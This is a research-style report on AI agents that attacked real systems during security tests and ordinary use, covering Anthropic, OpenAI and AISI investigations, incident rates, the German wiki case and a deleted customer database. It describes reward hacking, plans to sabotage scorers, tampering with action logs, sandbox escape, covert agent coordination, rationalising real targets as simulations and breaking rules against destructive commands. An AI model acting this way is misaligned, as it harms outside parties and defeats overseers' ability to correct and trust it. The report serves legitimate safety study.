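To test the mechanism directly, Anthropic trained a Claude model on 80 of its own training environments (each a task with its tools and scorer) in which models had cheated or reviewers had found that they could. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own scoring, and gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader.

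Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and found that this model carried it out in 38 percent of runs, while eight of the company's production models never did. The exploits were deliberately easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill.

This is the best evidence for the training explanation, because Anthropic also ran its simulations on a version of the model from before the extra training, and that version misbehaved less. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which flawed tasks are mixed with many sound ones. But flawed tasks are not rare. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems that included cheating and broken tasks. The company calls such defects "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior", though not the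 only cause.

### OpenAI's four patterns

OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment behind the July attack. It had AI monitors search the chains of thought from past training runs to find out where the patterns came from.

| Pattern | During training | In July |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Cheating and probing for weak points increased | Agents looked for solutions and for ways to fool the scorer |
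| Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks | No trend published | Agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked |
| Unauthorised communication | Overall rate roughly flat, but severe cases rose sharply | About 1,200 agents used the message board |
| Adopting other agents' goals | No trend published | Some agents set their own tasks aside to work for the group |

The training explanation predicts the rise in probing. Growing skill alone does not explain the rise, because OpenAI mostly counted attempts, such as searching for hidden files or testing the limits of a tool. But the published trend covers only part of one training run. Greenblatt and the METR staff did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so no one outside OpenAI has published a check of its analysis.

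The figures on communication are more mixed. Serious cases increased, such as agents passing one another data they were not supposed to share, but the overall rate did not, as it should have if training had rewarded every kind of unauthorised contact. OpenAI thinks the increase grew out of legitimate training in which agents get a tool for working together and do better when they use it. Without the tool, an agent would sometimes leave a note in a shared system as a memory aid, and another agent would find it and realise that it was not the only agent there.

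OpenAI's published evidence of persistence and borrowed goals comes from the July test, not from training. OpenAI also describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents happened to coincide. That description suggests a less general problem than the one Christiano fears.

### The role of impossible tasks

Nearly every incident that a tester has described in detail involved tasks with no permitted solution, or none that the agent could find. In May, OpenAI's agents lacked files they needed. In July, the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

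According to Greenblatt, ExploitGym's developers put the share of impossible targets even higher, at about 30 to 40 percent. If that is right, OpenAI's models must have passed some tasks with no honest solution. They could have done so because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag.

In Anthropic's incidents, Claude could not reach its target, lacked a package it needed, or had no working way to abort. Anthropic had never tested Claude on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Google and Meta have published too little to show whether their cases fit this pattern.

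An impossible task can teach an agent to cheat during training, or bring out an existing habit of cheating during a test. The 93 percent figure is evidence only of the second effect. It is also partly a result of agents spending longer on impossible tasks, because they keep searching for a solution instead of finishing. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason.

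The UK test is a useful comparison because its tasks did have a permitted solution. The faulty prompt hid this from some agents, but others had the instructions they needed and overstepped anyway. Those runs could reflect a habit learned in training, since bad test design cannot fully explain them. There were few such runs, as agents overstepped in only ten in total.

### Playing to the scorer

The July agents put a great deal of effort into working out how the test would score them. OpenAI calls this metagaming, which is when a model tries to score higher by reasoning about how its developers train or test it. One agent considered sabotaging the scoring program but dropped the plan because it was more than 90 percent sure it already had the right flag and thought the sabotage had more than a 10 percent chance of backfiring. The part of its reasoning that Greenblatt quotes is entirely about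 its score.

At least 20 percent of the agents that Greenblatt and the METR staff studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their actions. They did not seem interested in disguising their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full record could have read those too. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what models write in their chains of thought, and Greenblatt suggests that the agents may have learned in training that scorers do not look there. He allows that they may instead have got the idea from the published paper on ExploitGym.

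Training less easily explains why some agents risked their own chance of passing to help the group. An agent that had learned only to raise its own score should have let others take those risks, yet the investigators noticed no such free-riding. Of the 100 agents whose motives they sorted, 21 mentioned helping or strengthening the group. Training can still explain this if models learn whatever habits earned rewards, including cooperation, rather than a single-minded desire for points.

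In another 2026 finding, 66 of the same 100 agents showed a broad interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. This fits the essay's claim that agents also learn to seek generally useful abilities. However, an AI model classified the agents, and in July a credential was often immediately useful.

### Anthropic's search for a root cause

Claude had explained away evidence that it was attacking real systems, a fault Anthropic calls biased reasoning. When Anthropic looked for the origin of this fault, it found that the fault did not become more common as training went on, although it should have if reinforcement learning was teaching it. Mild forms appeared in 3.4 percent of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes early on and in 2.0 percent late in training. In four other models the rate fell or stayed roughly level. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

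This is evidence against the simple view that more training means more misalignment. It does not contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI counted attempts to probe, while Anthropic counted excuses. Many of the excuses were also about scoring. In 42 percent of the episodes Anthropic flagged for Mythos 5, the model reasoned that the tests would not check something, and in another 15.5 percent it guessed at the answer key.

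The search found two likely contributors. One is that Claude trains largely in simulations, so it may tend to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its surroundings were fake. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved as intended because of a flaw. In one episode, the model decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card, without clear permission, because it was only in a sandbox. It was right, but acting on the same reasoning on the open internet would do real harm.

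The other contributor is Anthropic's decision to leave certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. One practised on tasks that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible, and earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had weak evidence that this practice made models lazy, and its employees found the version without it much more usable. The company released that version, and now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 behave worse.

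A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned exercises. This is compatible with the training explanation, since agents that fixate on their task would look the same. It doesn't support the further claim that gaming tests leads to taking over. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, told Fortune (2026) that people worry about a model that "pretends that it's pursuing the goal, but actually pursues a different goal". He saw no sign of this in OpenAI's incident. Christiano's remark about evaluators is a reason for some caution, since a model that adjusts to what testers want would be good at appearing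 to have no other goals.

### A fixable fault or a growing tendency?

Some of this evidence suggests that the problem is fixable. Anthropic was able to produce the behaviour with a known set of flawed tasks, and to reduce biased reasoning with better tasks. It believes current methods can probably deal with the specific failures it found. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It also says that its agents attacked outside systems far less often in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers.

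But as agents become more capable, they will be able to cheat on more of the existing tasks. OpenAI's library task was sound in practice until an agent was good enough to find the flaw, and OpenAI reports that reward hacks have already become more complex. Developers are also adding tasks quickly. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and its human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from its automated monitors.

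Companies also want some of the behaviour that causes trouble. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for hard problems, and notes that finding a shortcut is often what a good agent should do. Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 shows that a developer can prefer a more usable model to a more careful one.

Training against cheating could also teach a model to avoid getting caught. When Anthropic added a new monitor to its training environments, it adjusted the monitor to avoid encouraging evasion. It had also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Detected cheating could therefore fall even if models still cheat just as often.

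The evidence that flawed tasks can produce dangerous habits is currently much stronger than the evidence that those habits inevitably grow as models become more capable. Developers can repair each fault they find, but more capable models will keep exposing new ones, so the risk depends largely on whether repairs keep pace.

Repeating Anthropic's experiment on models of different strengths would help to show whether stronger models develop worse habits from the same 80 flawed tasks. If they do not, quality control may be enough.

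Developers could also test repaired models on kinds of broken task that were absent from their training. This would help show whether a model has learned to stop when it meets a broken task or has only learned to avoid particular tricks, in which case it will look for others. The tests should also include tasks with a clear permitted solution. If an agent still oversteps on those, the cause can't be that the task is impossible.

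## Whether the models knew their targets were real

The models that attacked real systems may have mistaken them for simulations, or they may have suspected the systems were real and attacked anyway. An actor who fires a gun on a film set believing it holds blanks has made a mistake of fact, while one who suspects it is loaded and fires anyway shows a disregard for other people's lives. A model that sincerely took the internet for a simulation should stop once someone tells it the truth. If it would have attacked regardless, better information won't help much, and it might do the same in ordinary work.

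A model might also fail to check whether its target is real because checking would delay its task. This is close to the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in some of its models. The company also found recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could cause harm.

In August, AISI was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), so it could not tell which kind of failure it had seen. Both organisations have since run experiments to find out.

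### How to test what a model says it believes

A model's chain of thought is the obvious evidence of whether it knew its target was real, but Anthropic's accidental training on chains of thought makes them less trustworthy. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one such error, which exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the scoring system. The error affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but only Opus 4.6 was involved in Anthropic's four incidents.

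Anthropic also paused the recorded runs at various points and asked the model what it thought was going on. The model often answered "What's going on?" differently from a pointed question about the real internet.

Two other methods rely less on the model's account of itself. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the run, without context, and asked whether each came from a real system. It also used resampling, in which researchers edit the record of the run, re-run the model from that point and see whether it acts differently. One weakness of resampling is that when a re-run starts midway through an attack, the model may continue simply because the record shows it already attacking.

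Finally, Anthropic looked at the activity inside the model. One tool describes this activity in words, but its descriptions can include things that are not there. Another measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. Anthropic treats these readings as weak evidence.

AI models graded most of the results, and staff could not check them all. Comparisons between two versions of the same experiment are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

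### Claude Mythos 5: a belief that did little work

Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 79 percent of the outputs from its run to be signs of a real system. But during the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, about 1 percent of the total. It treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

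In one of those three cases, the model noticed PyPI's bot protection and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step, it correctly reasoned that uploading malicious code to the real PyPI would be unacceptable. It then avoided applying that rule by deciding that the internet was probably simulated, and it continued.

The model's answers to questions followed a similar course. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in about 88 percent of answers. That share had fallen to about 15 percent long before publication, and it was near zero when the model published the package. Over the same period, the model saw more and more of the real internet, which should have made it more likely to acknowledge such an effect.

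When the model said there was a small chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7 percent of these cases. In 56 percent, it retracted the statement and said the environment was certainly simulated. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent. The model acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

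The resampling results are the strongest evidence that the model didn't act only because it mistook real targets for simulated ones. Anthropic re-ran the episode from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with and without added realistic details such as security certificates. The details raised the share of re-runs in which the model noted that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But with or without them, it continued to act against outside systems in about 45 percent of re-runs. In one, it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

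A blunter edit did change the model's behavior. When the output stated that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22 percent of re-runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This change suggests that the model was not wholly indifferent to real harm, but it seems to have accepted a serious risk of harm as long as it could still reason that the target might be fake.

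Inertia also partly explains why the models continued. Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model should interact only with systems named in its task. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. With three of its own steps in between, it stopped only 40 percent of the time.

The internal readings may reflect doubts that the model did not write down. In 44 of the 234 steps where it explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the written description of its internal activity suggested that the surroundings were real. Other descriptions portrayed the model as building a justification for continuing, but these could just reflect the text it was writing, an argument that the internet was simulated.

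### Claude Opus 4.7: assumed permission

Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it usually identified as real. When Anthropic asked during the attack whether the company was real, the model's answer was yes 89 percent of the time. Its answers also indicated 75 percent of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. The reasons it gave for being authorised were that the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise's network.

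These are poor reasons. When Anthropic asked the model who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. Without being asked, it rarely raised the matter. In re-runs of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of cases.

Resampling confirmed that telling the model it lacked permission affected its behavior more than evidence that the company was real. In the original conditions, the model accessed the company's system in about 69 percent of re-runs. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67 percent. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those re-runs the model did nothing beyond reading. A firmer prohibition in the instructions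 reduced the rate to zero.

So Opus 4.7 made a careless mistake about permission. When asked to divide its confidence among three explanations, it gave an average probability of 25 percent to the target being a real company with no connection to the exercise. A human security tester with that much doubt would be expected to ask before deleting anyone's records.

The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. It never called its surroundings simulated, but in 87 percent of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. It raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unrelated in only 1 percent. Anthropic is less worried about this model, partly because it tried to abort the task and then tried to abort it seven more times.

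### The research model: a stop that rarely happened again

Anthropic's internal research model did more to check, using roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence was confusing, since the security certificates were genuine but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast.

The model still favored the answer that let it continue. It interpreted 31 percent of the evidence as a sign that the system was real, while a fresh copy of the model interpreted 66 percent that way. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model repeated the error 75 percent of the time, concluding that the internet was a simulation.

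When Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of re-runs. Replacing the company's name with an obviously fictional one reduced that rate to zero. When researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, the model always stopped.

The model therefore did respond to the fact that its target was real, once it had accepted this in its own reasoning. The low rate also doesn't prove that the model originally stopped by luck alone. It would probably have stopped eventually if it reconsidered afresh at each step, but it could have continued indefinitely if it was likely to repeat the same judgement each time. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

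When Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always stopped within four steps of finding that its target was down. When the model was given clear signs that the internet was real, but not permission to stop, it attacked none of the systems it had found. However, it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated, and each new search was another chance to mistake a real system for a fake one.

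Unlike Mythos 5, this model readily admitted its bias when asked, fully in 60 percent of answers and partly in the rest. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. But in 210 of those, it continued the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

### The UK replay

AISI tested whether facts about a human victim would have stopped Mythos 5. In the July incident, the model had tried to get malicious code past a software maintainer, whom it described as a "persona" in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point just before it submitted the code.

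Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers first removed language from this summary that wrongly suggested the maintainer was simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications. These stated, for example, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people.

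The researchers tested nine versions, with 0 to 16 clarifications, and ran each one 25 times for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the internet's responses, so nothing reached a real person. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which repeated that the people were real and told the model to undo what it had done to them, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

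The prohibition worked in the other 22, which resembles the result for Opus 4.7. The failure of the 16 clarifications is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 stopped when told plainly that its target was real. The placement of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, while AISI put its clarifications in a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps. If a few steps can weaken an instruction, a model could plausibly continue a plan already under way despite the facts in the summary.

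The model's arguments that the maintainer was fake were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common appeared in 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers. It was that the maintainer must be an AI planted by the testers because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. In about a third of the answers, the model made the circular argument that the exercise had to have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it.

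All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. Less capable Claude models used fewer of them, so a lack of ability does not explain the pattern. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, just as it had grown more certain in Anthropic's study. A separate AI model judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of 25 runs and simulated in only one.

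Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in conditions where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found at most a slight gap in the OpenAI models and a clear one in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

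To see whether the behaviour was specific to this incident, the researchers also built 100 simulated security exercises in which an outside party was available to attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. GPT-5.5 never did, but its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles, which is less reassuring than a refusal on principle because a more capable model might overcome them. Newer Claude models rarely or never tried to deliver malicious code, though they more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested. The study included no models from Google or Meta.

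The main difficulty with all these experiments is that the targets were simulated. In 89 percent of runs in the larger study, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. This is less of a problem for Mythos 5, which considered that the results might be simulated in only 9 percent of its replay runs.

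### OpenAI's agents: limits recognised and ignored

The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had little need to suppose that their target was simulated. They wanted the company's real records, and a replica would have been of little use. Their instructions also warned that any approach other than the assigned one would fail, and the agents discussed this limit at length.

Greenblatt and the METR staff found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating. The agents were also generally inclined to help their "peers". Better information about Hugging Face would probably have changed little, since the agents already knew the facts that mattered.

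The agents may, however, have been confused about authority and taken one another's assignments as instructions, possibly because they had been trained to work together. But another agent's approval is not permission from Hugging Face, and many of the agents had recognised the limits before they joined.

This evidence comes mostly from chains of thought, as did the July claim about Claude that Anthropic had to withdraw. It deserves somewhat more trust, because calling a target simulated gives an agent an excuse to carry out its plan, while calling the plan unethical does not.

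### Is "knowing" the right word?

People usually judge what someone believes from what they say, what they do and how they respond to evidence. These signs mostly point to the same belief in humans, but they conflicted in Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

A model that answers a direct question correctly can work out the truth from the information it has, but it may have thought about the victim only when asked, after it had already acted. In AISI's replay, models explicitly considered real harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked. In many of the others, they may never have thought of it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a model could give the right answer when asked but fail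 to use it while working.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, so it is too strong to say the model knew throughout that it was attacking real people, if that means it consciously lied. But it is too generous to say the model thought it was in a simulation, because that belief grew firmer despite evidence against it, and weakening the belief often left the behaviour unchanged. The legal standard of what a person should have known is useful here, because Mythos 5 had enough information to stop and check but never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

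The stated belief may still have mattered. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Perhaps the model does such harm only when it holds this belief, in which case removing the belief should help. Or it may state the belief as an excuse whenever it has already settled on a harmful plan.

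Evaluators can't determine whether a model knew its targets were real by accepting its claim to be in a simulation. OpenAI has reported such claims in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where models were doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

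In the existing tests, believing in a simulation helped the model finish its task. A useful next experiment would present the same mixed evidence but give the model a task it is allowed to complete only if its surroundings are real. If Mythos 5 then concluded that they were real, it would be believing whatever let it finish the task. If it still concluded that they were simulated, the better explanation would be a habit from training, which takes place largely in simulations.

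To find out how much the model cares about harm, researchers could separately vary whether it learns that the target is real, whether it learns that it has no permission, and whether it can quit without penalty. They should put each piece of information sometimes in the latest message and sometimes far back in the record, and start each run before any attack is under way. If the model stopped only when someone forbade the attack, even when it had just been clearly told that the victim was real, it would be showing disregard for harm. If it stopped whenever the facts were recent but not when they were far back, it would have trouble keeping track of them during long tasks.

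The target would ideally be a live system whose owner had agreed to the test, with human volunteers in place of the maintainer and hidden barriers to keep the agent from reaching anyone else. A model that called such a target simulated would be wrong, which would remove the main doubt about the replays so far. OpenAI could also let outside researchers run this test on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It has deactivated and encrypted that model, so nobody can test what would have stopped it until OpenAI restores access.

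## How often it happens, and whether it happens outside security tests

Nobody knows how often AI agents under test act against real systems. Several organisations have published counts, but each counted something different, and the rates range from one run in five to one in tens of millions.

### The published counts

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. A fourth incident, in transcripts the search missed, brought the total to seven runs.

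Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 2 percent of transcripts that the scan flagged and found nothing else as severe as the four known incidents.

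Agents overstepped in ten AISI runs, nine of the 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted none in the 44 runs across the other five models.

OpenAI's July test allows only a rough estimate of how often this happens, because Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) puts the total number of agents at "tens of thousands".

| Search or test | What counts as a case | Cases | Rate per 100,000 |
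|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search | Break-in at a real organisation | 6 of 141,006 runs | About 4 |
| Anthropic, wider search | Incident as severe as the known four | 7 runs, in about 481 million transcripts | About 0.0015 |
| AISI, all models | Any action on the internet beyond the test's limits | 10 of 122 runs | About 8,200 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | The same | 9 of 43 runs | About 21,000 |
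| OpenAI, July | Joining the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents | Roughly 700 to 7,000 |

### Why the rates are so far apart

Six out of 141,006 runs is about 4 in 100,000. Nine out of 43 is about 21 percent, which is nearly 5,000 times the first rate.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how often agents could reach real systems. The incident rate is the share of runs in which an agent can reach real systems, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it attacks one. AISI gave every agent internet access, so its first share was 100 percent. Anthropic's is unknown, because the company counted runs that could have had access and has not said how many did. If only 1 percent did, the rate among those runs would be 6 in about 1,410, or 0.4 percent, a hundred times the headline rate.

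The tasks also differed. All four Claude Opus 4.7 runs came from a single exercise, the one with the naming mistake. The rate for that exercise must be far above the average, but Anthropic has not published how many times it ran the exercise. In the company's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, which had no solution within its limits, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80 percent of runs. A model that very rarely misbehaves overall can therefore still misbehave most of the time under some conditions.

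How often this happens also depends on the model. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an outlier among its models, and in AISI's test GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 3 percent of runs.

Finally, AISI counted any distinct action beyond the test's limits as a case, even if it failed, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. By Anthropic's standard, AISI might have had only a few cases or none, instead of ten, because its agents' most serious attempts failed.

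The measured rate of 21 percent comes from only 43 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. That range assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not, because later agents found and used the accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub. Anthropic's six runs are not independent either, since four of them came from that one exercise.

### From a rate to a number of incidents

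Anthropic's rate is about 43 cases per million runs. If each run carried that risk, the chance of at least one case would pass 50 percent after about 16,000 runs. OpenAI launched more agents than that on a single test in July. At AISI's rate for Mythos 5, a million runs would produce about 209,000 cases.

Neither figure is much of a guide to the public's use of AI, because the agents in both sets of tests had instructions to hack and no cyber safeguards. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use. But customers often give their agents internet access and real passwords, which test designers usually try to avoid. Even if the rate of serious incidents is much lower in public use than in the tests, there could still be many incidents because there are so many more runs. Anthropic's description of the 481 million transcripts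 it searched does not mention customers' use of Claude, so the search does not establish how often serious incidents happen in public use.

### Cases that a search misses

A search that misses cases makes the rate look lower than it is. If it finds only half of them, the true rate is twice the measured one. Overcounting is less likely to last, because staff can check each reported incident and discard false alarms, but nobody checks the cases the search missed.

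Anthropic cannot correct its first rate simply by adding the seventh run, because the missed transcripts also increase the total number of runs. The company has not published how many runs they add.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it catches most cases. A search that catches only half of all cases would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The first scan would also have dropped any case that left no obvious sign of internet access. The reviewer was an AI model, which an agent's reasoning can mislead, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

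Collections of news reports can misdate events and list them more than once. One AI-generated entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates events from the spring of 2026 to 2024. Another, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), lists the same events and dates them to 2023. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that gathered 698 incidents from public transcripts and found a fivefold rise in six months. Without knowing how many agents were in use, nobody can tell whether agents were behaving worse or there were just more of them and more people posting about incidents.

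### The German wiki

There is evidence that agents attack real systems even when testers haven't told them to hack, contrary to what some sceptics say. The clearest example comes from DseWiki, a little-used German website about programming that anyone can edit. In late August 2026, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, were searching the internet for traces of unauthorised AI agents. They found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site, Reuters reported on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

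Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes the agents' work as web research. OpenAI had apparently tried to let them read websites but not post to most of them, but they found sites where they could post. Their tasks seem to have had a time limit, so they left answers for one another. The messages fit web research, because the agents were looking up things like construction wages and cancer statistics. They fit less well with the account in Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), which calls the work a likely test of hacking ability.

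The agents began posting links on DseWiki on 24 May, and a volunteer moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week. Because the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it stopped soon after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down.

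It is unclear how many agents took part. Ars Technica reports 3,700 different names, but the agents chose these themselves, and one agent could have used several.

Researchers soon found more sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. Agents also used access keys that other people had left exposed online to download crime figures from an FBI website. The figures were public, and the researchers stress that the agents did not break into a private database. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are a few posts, and the volunteers have not linked the activity on most of the sites to any company.

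The wiki case was an escape in the broad sense, because the agents were allowed to use the web but did things there that OpenAI had tried to prevent. They kept going after a person tried to stop them, so it was not an accident. OpenAI's spreadsheet agent had also overstepped its limits that May without being told to hack.

The harm was also far smaller than in the security tests. A moderator lost time and a quiet website filled with junk, but nobody reported stolen private data. So agents sometimes overstep without being told to hack, but almost all known cases of them breaking into companies come from tests that asked them to break into something.

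The best published rate from outside security tests is for Claude Mythos Preview, which got around network restrictions in about 10 of every 100,000 training episodes. That is more than twice the rate in Anthropic's first search. However, the model was only downloading data, which is much less serious than breaking into a company.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper, describes an AI agent called ROME that its developers trained on Alibaba's cloud. The cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

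The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside hacker, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. The times of the alerts matched episodes in which ROME was running code, and the training records showed that the agent had started the actions itself. In the most striking episode, it opened a remote-access connection to a machine outside the cloud. Its tasks neither included nor required mining or such a connection.

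The outside connection was an escape during training. The mining was a misuse of the team's own computers. It raised the team's costs but did not require the agent to escape. The paper attributes both to reinforcement learning and calls them "instrumental side effects", meaning that the agent acquired generally useful resources while learning to do its tasks.

This explanation is possible but incomplete, because mining would not have helped ROME with a programming task. The paper also omits the records themselves, who controlled the outside machine, and where the money would have gone. Malicious code in a public software project used for training might produce similar traffic, although the team's reading of its records counts against that. If the account is right, ROME is the closest known case to an agent gathering resources for no purpose connected with its task. The paper does not report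 how often the behaviour occurred. The team used its statistical analysis of the records to sort the behaviour into types.

### Deleted data in ordinary use

Agents have also done damage while working for paying customers. In April 2026 Cursor, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test area when it ran into a problem with login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, although its instructions forbade destructive commands unless someone asked for them.

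The volume held PocketOS's live data and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company eventually recovered the data, but warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account of what it did.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the cloud provider let a single command erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, and that the agent had found an access key with much wider permissions than anyone at the company realised.

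The agent was working on its own customer's systems and nobody was testing it, so this was not an escape. It was mostly an accident, because the agent apparently did not know what the volume contained. But the agent also broke a clear rule, using a key it had found by chance, much as agents in the security tests used credentials they happened to find. Ordinary permissions were enough to cause a 30-hour outage, which is more disruption than several of the escapes are known to have caused.

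### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the broadest look at misbehaviour outside hacking exercises, scores each of its 44 cases on how far the agent knowingly overreached and how deceptive it was. Twenty-five cases involved at least some knowing overreach and some deception. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely.

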